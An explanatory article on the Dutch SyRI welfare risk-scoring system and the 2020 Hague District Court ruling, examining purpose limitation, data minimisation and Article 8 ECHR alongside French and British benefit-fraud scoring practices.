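# Data minimisation and purpose limitation in government risk-scoring of benefit claimants: the SyRI case and its lessons

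## How benefit claimants are scored, and the data protection rules that apply

Purpose limitation, a principle of European data protection law, bars a body that collected personal data for one specified purpose from using them for an incompatible one. Data minimisation, another principle of that law, allows a body to process only the data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. Both principles are harder to follow when a government pools records from many agencies to decide which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud or overpayment. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch system of this type, lost its legal basis in February 2020, when The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law behind it breached the right to respect for private life.

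Risk scores prompt only a small share of benefit checks, at least in France, where good figures exist. The French family benefit offices (*caisses d'allocations familiales*, CAF) pay 13.8 million households a month. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), they carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, on nearly one claimant in two. Of these checks, 92% were automatic corrections after a data exchange with another body. Risk scores prompted 166,000 checks, under 1% of the total, but these included almost half of inspectors' on-site checks.

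### From a claim form to a decision

Ms Visser, an invented claimant, works part-time in a bakery, rents a flat with her 20-year-old son, and receives housing benefit and a top-up for low earnings. The amounts depend on her rent, her wages, her son's income and who else lives in the flat, all of which she declared when she applied. Other bodies also hold records about her that they collected for their own tasks. The tax office has the wages her employer reports, the municipality has a list of residents at her address, and the vehicle authority has a record of who keeps a car there.

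The benefit office links these records using Ms Visser's citizen number. Without a shared number, it has to match records by name, birth date and address, and can combine two people with similar details in one file. An analyst then turns the linked file into risk indicators, facts that the system treats as signs of higher risk. The Dutch rules on SyRI set a low threshold, defining an indicator as any information that makes a particular circumstance plausible. Ms Visser has three indicators: a man who does not appear in her claim keeps a car at her address, her son is old enough to work, and her wages change from month to month.

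The indicators produce a risk score, which ranks her household by the estimated chance of fraud, error or overpayment. To decide whom to check, the office can flag everyone above a threshold, or it can rank all claimants and let inspectors work from the top. CAF uses the second method. It scores every claimant each month, and inspectors choose from the ranked list, also considering other information and, for visits, a sensible route. A high score at CAF does not automatically lead to a check.

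Suppose an inspector picks Ms Visser, asks for payslips and bank statements, and perhaps visits the flat. The inspector may find that the car belongs to a brother who works abroad and that her claim was correct. She is then a false positive, a person whom the system flagged as a risk although she did nothing wrong. Alternatively, her son may have taken a job in the spring without her realising that his wages counted, and the office demands nine months of overpayments back. She may also have hidden a partner on purpose, or the office may find that it has been paying her too little.

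Fraud differs from error only in intent, which registers do not record. CAF describes nearly all its checks as a search for mistakes in declarations, and 7% of the checks prompted by its score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. "Fraud detection" is therefore an imprecise name for most of this work, which matters because the law requires an office to state its purpose.

### Matching, points and trained models

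The middle of the chain can use quite different methods. **Data matching** compares linked records to find contradictions. For example, Ms Visser declared wages of €900 a month, but her employer reported €1,100. She can explain this specific discrepancy by showing that the higher figure includes holiday pay or that her employer made a mistake. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) matches its claims against other agencies' records on housing, students, mortgages and immigration, and uses a credit reference company's data to look for undeclared partners. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced this together from 51 freedom of information requests, only seven of which the department had answered in full.

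Matching records can have serious consequences for claimants even without a predictive model, depending on what the office does next. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament of 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended while its Risk Review Team looked at their claims. Currie and Spring give a running total from that year of 177,638 suspended claims, of which the department had reinstated 7,221. The rest were not necessarily fraudulent, since some claimants may have given up or still been waiting. The department later said that this team used matched records on claims in payment and no predictive model.

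In a **points-based profile**, officials decide which facts count and how many points each is worth, and the score is the total. If the unexplained car brings 4 points, the grown-up son 2 and the irregular wages 1, Ms Visser scores 7. The office flags her if the cut-off is 6, but does not look at her file if it is 8. The Dutch State described SyRI's risk model to the court in roughly these terms, with more points for less probable indicators. Anyone who has the list of indicators and points can follow the arithmetic, but nobody can tell whether a car deserves 4 points without comparing the points with the results of actual checks.

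A **statistical model** takes its weights from past cases. Analysts collect files whose outcome they know, choose a target, and fit a formula that best separates the files that meet the target from those that do not. CAF's target is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasts at least six months. Its formula is a logistic regression, one of the simplest methods of this kind:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

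Here p is the estimated probability that a household meets the target, each x is a fact about the household, and each b is a weight. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds, and each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In the version of the model that covers payments since France began to pre-fill income declarations, a child over 19 in the household multiplies the odds by 2.1, and an average of more than €250 a month from the French top-up for low earners multiplies them by 2.6, though neither fact involves any wrongdoing. For example, a household with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If both facts apply, the odds rise to about 0.61, a probability of 38%.

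The tools give an inspector different reasons to look into a claim. A mismatch means that at least one of two records is wrong, while a score from a trained model means that Ms Visser's household resembles others that had overpayments, which she has no way to explain away.

The scores also depend heavily on which past cases the analysts used. DWP's Advances Model scores people who ask for an early loan against Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. DWP trained it on past fraudulent requests, according to a 2025 article in Counsel, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales. If staff had found those cases by looking harder at some groups than at others, the model's weights would partly reflect that uneven scrutiny. CAF avoided this particular problem by fitting its model to 12,000 files that it had drawn at random and audited.

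The legal term for scoring is profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Points systems and trained models clearly qualify. Whether matching qualifies is less clear, but in the SyRI case the State did not dispute that its linking of data was profiling, though it maintained that the system only compared existing facts for discrepancies.

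### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016) defines processing very broadly, to include collection, combination, consultation and erasure, so every step in Ms Visser's chain counts as processing. The Regulation does not cover the work of police and prosecutors on criminal offences, so a case that ends in a prosecution at some point comes under other rules.

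Article 5(1)(b), the rule on purpose limitation, requires data to be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bans further processing that is incompatible with them. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, says in *Principles of Data Protection* that a body should settle those purposes when it collects the data. The municipality recorded Ms Visser's address to run elections and send out letters, but the benefit office now wants to use it to test whether she lives alone. The rule allows reuse for a compatible purpose, and legislation can permit other reuse, but somebody has to justify it.

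Article 5(1)(c), the rule on data minimisation, requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The rule has no meaning without a purpose to measure the data against. If the office wants to find undeclared partners, the son's school record is irrelevant and the car's relevance is arguable. If it wants to "combat abuse", almost any record might help, and little can be excluded as unnecessary. A vague purpose therefore also weakens the limit on how much data the office can use. The requirement that data be adequate sets a minimum too, which an office would not meet if it inferred a partner from a parked car alone.

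Processing also needs a legal ground from the list in Article 6(1). Consent rarely works for benefits, because Article 4(11) requires it to be freely given and Ms Visser needs the money for her rent. Public authorities carrying out their tasks cannot rely on "legitimate interests", the flexible ground that many companies use. In practice, that leaves a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) or a task in the public interest under Article 6(1)(e). For both, Article 6(3) requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim. Article 6(3) also allows the law to specify the types of data, the people concerned, the recipients and the storage periods, and a law that omits these details is harder to defend as proportionate. Someone who disputes a benefit score may therefore end up challenging the legislation behind it.

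Britain has kept its own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), with slightly different wording in Article 5(1)(b). The EU text may change too. In October 2026 the member states announced a negotiating position on proposed amendments in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position would keep the definition of personal data, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

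### Article 8 of the Human Rights Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a separate treaty, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets. Article 8(1) protects the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8(2) allows a state to interfere with that right only on three conditions.

The interference must be in accordance with the law. It must have some basis in domestic law, and people must be able to find that law and foresee how it will affect them. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, a case about stored fingerprints and DNA, the Strasbourg court also required clear rules on storage, use, access and destruction, to guard against abuse.

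An interference with the right to private life must pursue a legitimate aim from a closed list, which includes the economic wellbeing of the country. Controlling benefit spending clearly falls under that aim.

The intrusion must be necessary in a democratic society, which is usually the most disputed requirement. The state has to show that the intrusion meets a pressing social need, that it is no greater than the aim justifies (proportionality), and that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim (subsidiarity). Suppose the office wants to know whether Ms Visser's son has a job. One query to the wage register would answer that, so a search through the family's debts and vehicles fails on subsidiarity, even if each extra record helped a little. Now suppose the only way to find a handful of small overpayments is to search the records of a whole district. That may pass on subsidiarity but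 fail on proportionality. Courts show restraint in reviewing these judgements because national authorities have some latitude, called the "margin of appreciation".

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention data minimisation, but the Hague District Court read the word "necessary" in Article 8(2) in the light of that principle, along with transparency and purpose limitation. It relied on Strasbourg case law, which already treats the protection of personal data as fundamental to private life, and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives at least the same protection as the Convention where their rights correspond. The court also took both sides' arguments to imply that the minimum protection under Article 8 includes the general principles of EU data protection law, and it saw no sign that the Convention protected people less than those principles do.

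A judge can use a principle in this way to assess a statute without proof that an official broke Article 5(1)(c) in Ms Visser's file. If the statute lets offices gather data without a proper test of whether they need it, the judge can count that against the government's case that the intrusion is necessary. This reasoning relied partly on the parties' positions, however, and a government that denied the overlap between the Convention and EU principles would force a court to argue the point at more length.

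### Why benefits are a hard case

Unlike a shop's customer, Ms Visser cannot go elsewhere if she dislikes the data policy. She must disclose her income and household or lose the money. She must also disclose information about people who never applied for anything, such as her son.

The state has an equally real interest in checking claims, because benefits come out of public money and go, in principle, only to those who qualify. The Hague judges accepted that fraud damages the solidarity behind the system, called adequate verification of claimants' data "vitally important", and agreed that governments should use new technology for it. Dutch courts had already allowed agencies to choose cases for inspection by linking limited sets of data, with risk profiles based on objective criteria, so a claim that the state may never link records would have failed.

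Accurate data can also benefit claimants. A quarter of the money that CAF corrected in 2024 was owed to them. Since March 2025, the French offices have pre-filled income declarations nationwide for two benefits, using figures from employers and social protection bodies. This should prevent many of the mistakes that inspectors used to find two years later. It is debatable whether pre-filling is less intrusive than a risk score, since the benefit office still receives wage data from employers, but claimants see the figures before the office uses them to pay benefits.

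Privacy and correct payment also depend on each other. The judges thought it plausible that weak or unclear data protection has a chilling effect, because people who do not trust the state with their data become less willing to provide them. That could make payments less accurate, since benefit offices still calculate much of what they pay from what claimants tell them, even with links to other registers.

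## How SyRI linked and scored people's records

Dutch agencies linked benefit records for about ten years before SyRI had its own law. In 2003 the tax, benefits and labour inspection authorities agreed to form joint "intervention teams" to combat tax fraud, benefit fraud and illegal employment. The National Intervention Teams Steering Group (LSI in Dutch) oversaw the teams. Its members came from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment and its Inspectorate, the tax administration, the employee insurance agency (UWV), the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), the municipalities, the immigration service, the police and the public prosecutor.

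In the Waterproof project of 2005, an early linking project described in the Hague District Court's judgment, officials checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. They compared water companies' consumption figures with the household details and wastewater units that regional water boards had on file. Very low consumption can mean that a claimant lives elsewhere, and high consumption can mean that a partner has moved in, although a leaking toilet also raises consumption. In response to the Dutch data protection authority's criticism of this linking, the social security investigation service set up a closed environment called the "black box", where it linked records for the regional teams and used them to develop risk profiles. That project ended in 2010.

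Between 2008 and 2014 the teams ran 160 projects and used SyRI's technique, or a precursor of it, in 22. Social affairs minister Asscher reported the results of the 21 completed ones to Parliament in a letter, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2015). Nineteen targeted neighbourhoods, one targeted a holiday park, and one used the land registry to look for undeclared property. Together they brought in about €22 million: €12.3 million, more than half, in tax assessments and fines, €3.4 million in corrected allowances, €4.8 million in recovered or terminated benefits and related fines, and €1.5 million in fines under labour law. Results ranged from nothing in a district of Almelo to €3 million in one Utrecht project.

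These are the best results on record for the technique, but they are hard to interpret. Asscher did not report how many people the teams flagged or how many of them had done nothing wrong, and he gave no figures for the 138 projects that did not use the technique. Inspectors who visit hundreds of addresses in a poor district will find some fraud however they choose the addresses.

### Who could take part, and with which data

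SyRI got its legal basis on 1 January 2014, through an amendment to the SUWI Act, which governs the Dutch work and income agencies. A decree then set out the details. The Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, commented on the draft in May 2014. Its remarks concerned, among other things, the safeguards for private life, the use of sensitive data and the register of risk reports, according to the minister's reply in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2014).

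Two or more designated bodies could form an alliance and apply to use SyRI. These bodies were the municipalities, UWV, the SVB, the tax administration, the immigration service and supervisory authorities such as the Inspectorate. The list was closed at any given moment, but the government could extend it by ministerial regulation, as it did in 2017 to add the immigration service. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes the number of participants as potentially open-ended. Police and prosecutors could not request a project or supply data to one, but they sat on the steering group and could ask for the resulting risk reports.

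The alliance had to be pursuing a purpose in the Act: to prevent and combat the unlawful use of public money in social security and income-dependent schemes, tax and social security fraud, or breaches of labour law. For that purpose it could draw on 17 categories of data, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Categories in the decree |
|---|---|
| Identity and home | identifying data; housing |
| Income and wealth | work; tax; property; pensions; debts; benefits, allowances and subsidies |
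| Duties and past conduct | fines and other administrative measures; history of compliance; grounds for exclusion from benefits; civic integration duties; duties to prepare for a return to work |
| Education and health | education funding; whether a person has health insurance |
| Business | trade data; permits and exemptions |

The decree mostly defines these categories by what the data can show. Housing data, for instance, are any data that can establish where a person actually lives. That wording would arguably include water consumption, although water companies were not on the list of suppliers. The health category is much narrower, since it covers only whether a person is insured and no medical information. A project did not have to use all 17 categories, but the State kept secret which data each project had used.

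### From request to risk report

To start a project, the alliance had to send the Minister of Social Affairs a request naming its members, its concrete aim, the start date and duration, the data each body would supply, and the risk model and indicators it wanted to use. The explanatory notes to the decree justify these requirements with the principle "select before you collect", because linking data without a specified model could turn into a fishing expedition. Each body also had to assess whether the project needed its data, whether the harm to people was proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would do. It made this assessment only for its own data.

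The steering group then advised the minister, who did not have to follow the advice. If the request met the conditions and there was enough capacity to link and analyse the files, the minister set a start date and announced the project in the government gazette. The minister was also the data controller for SyRI projects, the party legally responsible for the processing.

The decree gave the job of linking records to the Benefits Intelligence Agency (*Inlichtingenbureau*) rather than the minister. The agency was a foundation that already handled data exchange between municipalities and UWV. A witness named Sabir, questioned about the agency's role at a parliamentary inquiry hearing, said that officials could design SyRI only with safeguards built in, because it connected so much personal data (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

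The agency merged the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, keeping the key in a separate file. Software then compared all the coded records with the risk model. People, companies or addresses that scored high enough became "potential hits". The agency used the key to restore their identities and sent their data, without the key, to the Inspectorate's analysis unit. The Inspectorate therefore never learned the names of people below the cut-off, but SyRI had still linked and scored their records.

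In the second phase, analysts reviewed the hits by name and decided which were worth investigating. This was when they could remove false positives, for example by finding an innocent explanation for a mismatch. For the remaining hits, the minister sent risk reports to the bodies in the alliance. Each report named a person or company worth investigating and included the relevant linked data.

A risk report could lead to an investigation, but it did not count as proof and could not justify a sanction by itself. State Secretary Van Ark stressed this in her written answers to the MP Buitenweg (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2018). The report also stayed in a register for up to two years, and the person it concerned could find out about it by asking.

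The decree required the agency to destroy its data within four weeks of sending the hits to the minister. The Inspectorate had four weeks after its analysis to destroy the data of anyone it had cleared, and all other project data had to be destroyed within two years of the project's start. In the Eindhoven and Capelle aan den IJssel projects, the agency missed its four-week deadline by almost a year and a half. The ministry found out only because Buitenweg had asked questions about Capelle. Van Ark said that the files had stayed in a secure environment, accessible only to agency staff authorised to work on SyRI.

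Bodies that received risk reports had to tell the minister, within 20 months of the start of the project, what had resulted from the reports or why they had not followed them up. The minister had to use this feedback to evaluate the risk model, and the analysis unit could adjust the model. The feedback covered only people whom SyRI had flagged, so it could reveal false positives but not cases the model had missed.

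### How the points added up

SyRI's risk model was a points-based profile. The State told the Hague District Court that rarer indicators carried more points. It kept the actual indicators secret, but the legislative history gives examples, including a bank balance that grows very fast within a year, and a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. During the case, the State added the example of someone who receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple.

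The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a district has 10,000 households and that the cut-off is 4 points.

| Indicator | Households that have it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Two registers give different addresses for the same person | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Several garages and several newly registered vehicles | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Single person's assistance with a couple's healthcare allowance | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |

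A man with garages, vehicles and an address mismatch scores 3 and stays anonymous. A woman with an address mismatch and the wrong healthcare allowance scores 4, and the agency restores her name. The points for each indicator are the negative base-10 logarithm of the proportion of households with that indicator, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the woman's two indicators are independent, one household in 10,000 should have both.

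The two mismatches are probably not independent, however. If the woman separated from her husband in March and one office has not yet updated its records, the separation explains both. In the extreme case where everyone with the wrong allowance also has an address mismatch, the combination occurs in ten households instead of one. The score then overstates how unusual her case is, and she depends on an analyst to notice the error.

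Rarity is also poor evidence of fraud. An indicator is informative if it is more common among incorrect claims than correct ones, and a fact can be very rare without meeting that condition. The State replied that the Inspectorate had validated its models and used only indicators that had pointed to abuse in practice. That would largely meet the objection, but the State did not show the court how the validation was done.

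The State also called SyRI a "simple decision tree". Strictly speaking, a decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, which is a different method from scoring by points. A system can combine the two, but the State disclosed neither the tree nor the points, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. The claimants in the court case believed SyRI used data mining and deep learning (self-learning models with many layers). The judges could not check either account. They assumed SyRI was not using such techniques at the time, but noted that the law allowed them.

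The government also denied that SyRI predicted whether someone could commit an offence. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about words. SyRI looked for signs of existing irregularities and did not forecast future ones. But Asscher's 2015 letter describes the people selected by its forerunners as having a presumed higher risk of committing fraud, which for those people amounts to a prediction.

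### Five projects and their results

The agencies launched five SyRI projects after the decree took effect: one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem's Schalkwijk district, and two in Rotterdam (one in the Afrikaander neighbourhood, the other in Bloemhof and Hillesluis). The State confirmed to the court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". By then the Inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which was designed for neighbourhoods.

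From 2018 the steering group also had a map of where its members had found violations, and it wanted to use this map to choose projects of all kinds. According to its minutes (LSI, 2018), the steering group told the group preparing the 2019 plan to choose a few "red" municipalities. One member pointed out that the teams would also have to investigate areas in other colours, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the map was right.

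The best-documented SyRI project was in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town of about 66,000 people bordering Rotterdam. The municipality wanted a joint approach to five poor neighbourhoods. The final report, VNG Kenniscentrum Handhaving & Naleving's *Wijkgerichte Aanpak Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), lists single-parent families and labour migrants among the target groups but does not specify whether SyRI gave points for either characteristic. The local police declined to share information because they thought the law on police data did not allow it.

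The minister approved the use of SyRI in April 2016, but the Benefits Intelligence Agency lacked the capacity to link data for Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. The team started without SyRI, using addresses its members already considered suspicious, partly on the basis of "professional intuition". It investigated 113 of them and found no violation in 62. Buitenweg, who had read an article on the AlgorithmWatch website, asked about these cases as if SyRI had selected them. Van Ark answered in 2018 that it had not, and that SyRI had separately produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses.

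As far as Van Ark could establish, nobody investigated any of the 41. According to a draft of the final report that Buitenweg quoted, the signals mostly concerned things the agencies already knew, outdated information or, for example, a bank account held by an administrator who managed the claimant's money. In Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), the state secretary instead said that the links had not worked properly because some data fields had been wrong. Both explanations may be true, since wrongly filled fields can produce meaningless discrepancies.

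The ministry had mistakenly published the draft instead of the final report. The final report omitted the draft's statement that SyRI had led to no investigations. Van Ark conceded that her answers had been confusing, and she could not find out why the text had changed (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020). The government released the final version with the *Brief bij antwoorden op Kamervragen over het gebruik van SyRI* (Rijksoverheid, 2020), two weeks after the court's judgment.

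The steering group put the financial result of the Capelle project at over €1.1 million. According to the itemised figures in the final report, three quarters of this, €864,000, was an estimate of what the municipality and the national government would save from stopping 15 social assistance payments. Recovered benefits, fines and corrected allowances came to about €258,000. If Van Ark was right that no investigation followed from SyRI's reports, none of these sums resulted from SyRI. It is also unknown how much of the total involved fraud because, as she told Buitenweg, the agencies do not record whether a violation was deliberate.

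Less is known about the other projects. In June 2018 the steering group held back the final report on Eindhoven until its authors had clarified the passages on SyRI and backed up their claim that the neighbourhood had become more liveable. It adopted the report that September, while still waiting for feedback on the risk reports. The Haarlem project had ended by March 2019, after difficult preparation. The judgment gives no outcome for the Afrikaander neighbourhood.

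In Bloemhof and Hillesluis, the municipality put the data of all households into SyRI from 25 June 2018, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018). It planned to start checks in October. The partners then spent months disagreeing about privacy paperwork, and the data became outdated. Their lawyers believed the GDPR barred them from updating the risk reports with local information, so inspectors might have visited homes using records from the previous year.

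In the summer of 2019 the steering group advised ending the project because the data were out of date and the partners were far from agreeing on a plan. The trade union FNV (2021), which had joined the court case against SyRI, says instead that Mayor Aboutaleb stopped the project because he seriously doubted that it was lawful, although a majority of the city council wanted to continue. The city had never received any information from the risk reports, and the ministry was to destroy them once the project stopped.

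## What the court decided about SyRI, and what it left open

SyRI was already before a court when the Rotterdam project collapsed. In March 2018 five organisations and two well-known writers, the novelist Tommy Wieringa and the philosopher Maxim Februari, had sued the Dutch State. The first-named claimant was the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM). The trade union FNV joined later that year. The claimants also ran a campaign called "Suspected in Advance" and discussed the case on popular talk shows (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*). Three judges of the Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020.

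The claimants wanted the court to declare that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. None of them was contesting a decision about their own benefits. The legislation consisted of Section 64 of the SUWI Act, which lets public bodies form alliances and share data; Section 65, the legal basis for SyRI; and Chapter 5a of the decree, which contained the detailed rules.

Dutch courts may not test legislation against the Constitution, but they can apply human rights treaties directly, as Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) explain in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*. The claimants therefore relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The State accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the parties disputed whether Article 8(2) justified the interference. Numbers in brackets below refer to paragraphs of the judgment.

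### Aim and need: the part the State won (6.73 to 6.78)

Both sides agreed that SyRI served a legitimate aim, the country's economic wellbeing, but disagreed about whether it met a pressing social need. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and social assistance fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants in the case did not contest these figures. The court also took account of indirect damage, such as a loss of confidence in financial institutions, and accepted that the need was pressing (6.76).

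The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing and that stricter checks on new applications would make later investigations unnecessary. The judges saw too little evidence that such checks could replace SyRI. On the poor results, they held that European Court of Human Rights case law does not require a state to establish in advance that an instrument works (6.77). This holding was generous to the State, given what had happened in Capelle and Rotterdam. It also means that the judgment is not authority for requiring an agency to prove a score effective before using it.

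The judgment is unclear about how strictly the court reviewed the legislation. The judges announced a full review (6.43), but later wrote that the State's margin of appreciation called for restraint (6.73). Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), lawyers who annotated the judgment, find these statements contradictory. They argue that the European Court of Human Rights grants the margin to the state as a whole, including its courts, so it does not oblige a Dutch judge to defer to the Dutch legislature. They think the court should have shown less restraint because SyRI intruded deeply on people's lives and affected fundamental rights. A stricter review would not have changed the outcome, but the State might have found it harder to establish a pressing need.

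### The "special responsibility" for new technology (6.66 to 6.72, 6.84 and 6.85)

The claimants relied heavily on Strasbourg rulings about police and security services intercepting communications. The Hague judges thought those cases too different to follow directly. They preferred *S. and Marper*, the 2008 ruling on stored fingerprints and DNA, because it contains more general reasoning about data protection.

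The Hague judges used *S. and Marper* partly to leave open whether the SyRI rules were clear enough to be a proper legal basis (6.71 and 6.72). In that case, the Strasbourg judges had not decided whether the interference was in accordance with the law, because this overlapped with the question of whether the safeguards were adequate. They examined the safeguards as part of necessity, and the Hague judges did the same.

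Appelman and colleagues doubt that the judges were right to skip the legality test. They point out that the criteria come from a different field, and that skipping the test makes secrecy look like a defect that a government can repair by adding safeguards. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, conclude that digital welfare projects are likely to fail basic requirements of legality. The claimants might therefore have won on this ground too.

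The Hague judges also drew on *S. and Marper*, in which the Strasbourg court held that "any State claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. They acknowledged that the Dutch legislature claimed no such role and that SyRI did not involve keeping DNA profiles indefinitely (6.84). They still held that the State had a special responsibility, because the technology develops quickly and can intrude deeply, while the people affected can hardly gauge what it does to their private lives (6.85).

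The Hague court's reasoning changes the principle considerably. The Strasbourg court was referring to states that are first to adopt a technology, whereas the Hague court was concerned that people cannot see how a system affects them, which is just as much a problem in the tenth country to adopt it. The Hague version therefore covers many more governments, but it has only the authority of a district court.

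Appelman and colleagues interpret the special responsibility as a higher standard for governments that introduce such systems. They doubt that a framework law that leaves most details to later decrees can meet it. This responsibility had no separate legal consequence in the SyRI case, but it helps explain why the judges expected so much of the safeguards.

### Transparency (6.87 to 6.95)

The judges called transparency the leading principle of data protection. They found that the SyRI legislation did not specify which facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. The government had offered a few examples, such as the owner of several lock-up garages, but did not explain what verifiable information these examples were based on. The legislation also contained nothing about the type of algorithm, how the indicators were validated or how the Inspectorate's analysts worked (6.87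 to 6.89).

The judges found it hard to see how someone could contest a risk report without knowing how SyRI had produced it. People whom SyRI had scored but not flagged could not know whether the State had used their data properly, either. Destroying their data promptly did not solve this, because the right to private life includes being reasonably able to track one's own data (6.90).

The legislation did not oblige anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their records or produced a report on them. The only compulsory announcement was a notice in the government gazette. In Bloemhof and Hillesluis, residents could get a model letter explaining the project, but the law did not require one (6.54). If Ms Visser had lived in a district without such letters, she could have found out about a risk report by asking for access to the register, but she would have had no reason to ask.

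The claimants also argued that SyRI was discriminatory and stigmatising. If investigators search only in "problem districts", they will find more irregularities there than elsewhere, which confirms the districts' reputation. The judges held that choosing such districts was not necessarily disproportionate. However, they saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with a low socio-economic status or an immigration background (6.93).

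The judges could not assess from the legislation whether the State had neutralised this risk. Analysts checked the hits for false positives, but the judges considered this insufficient because nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection (6.94).

On transparency, the judges required insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" further legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it (6.95). They did not hold that every risk model must be public, so a new law might, for example, keep the indicators secret and have independent experts inspect them. The judges did not specify which safeguards would be enough.

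The court recorded the State's reason for keeping the model secret but did not rule on whether it was a good one. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* goes further than the judgment in saying that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

### How secrecy hurt the State's defence

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the government had also kept SyRI's workings from Parliament, for fear that they would become public. It did not disclose them in court either, so it could not prove its claim that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" (6.49). The judges assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but this helped the State little because the legislation under review allowed its use.

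Because the State kept its indicators secret, it also could not show that they pointed to fraud or were free of bias. It had trouble showing that a project needed all its data, since that depends on what the indicators are (6.100). If an indicator compares two addresses, for example, a project needs address records but perhaps not pension records.

Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that the State could have used a rule of Dutch civil procedure that lets a party show confidential material only to the judges. But they doubt that this would have saved the legislation, because the data were so sensitive that the law itself should have guaranteed transparency. Their doubt seems justified, since the legislation allowed new models with new indicators, and even a flawless model for Capelle would not have shown that later models were sound.

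### A clear purpose, but too much data and no independent review (6.96 to 6.106)

The Hague District Court held that the purpose clause in Section 64 was "in itself" sufficiently specific, and that it was clear in advance why agencies had to supply data. The court also accepted the large number of policy areas, from benefits to taxes and labour law, given the importance of fighting fraud and the State's margin of appreciation. In that respect it found no violation of purpose limitation (6.96).

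The judges objected to the combination of these purposes with a very wide range of data and the lack of a comprehensive, independent review beforehand (6.97). The decree contained a closed list of 17 categories of data, but they agreed with the Council of State's earlier remark that it was hard to think of any personal data the list would exclude (6.98).

The test of necessity therefore had to be the main limit on the data, and the legislation left this test to the participating agencies, each of which looked only at its own files (6.99). Suppose three agencies want to investigate Ms Visser's district. The municipality explains why it should supply addresses, the tax administration why it should supply wages, and UWV why it should supply employment records. Each explanation may be sound, but nobody has to ask whether the project needs all three files, or how much they reveal about her once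 combined. The State argued that the separate assessments added up to a comprehensive one, but the judges did not accept this (6.100).

The steering group looked at whole projects, but its non-binding advice had no explicit basis in law, and its members represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate had a seat on the steering group, could take part in projects, and analysed the hits that led to risk reports. The State did not explain how it kept these roles apart (6.101).

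The State had carried out one data protection impact assessment, for the legislation as a whole, and considered further ones for individual projects unnecessary. The judges could not accept this without a better explanation, since the assessment predated the GDPR and there had been only five projects to assess (6.105). However, Appelman and colleagues note that the judges did not treat the missing project assessments as a violation in themselves.

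On purpose limitation and data minimisation, the court concluded that the legislation contained too few safeguards (6.106). It did not find that any agency had used data for an incompatible purpose, or that any particular project had used too much data. The court's press summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court), leaves out both principles and mentions only that SyRI was insufficiently transparent and verifiable, which may be why the second half of the reasoning is less well known.

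### Why older rulings on record linking did not help the State (6.102)

To defend SyRI, the State cited the older Dutch rulings in favour of record linking. Two of these, from December 2009 and April 2010, came from the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for most benefit disputes. The Hague judges did not disagree with those rulings and confirmed that a supervisory authority's use of risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8.

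The court gave two reasons for treating SyRI differently from older cases. Agencies in those cases had exchanged a limited set of data, whereas SyRI could use large amounts of different kinds of data from many sources. The older risk profiles also had objective criteria to justify them, while nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI's had any.

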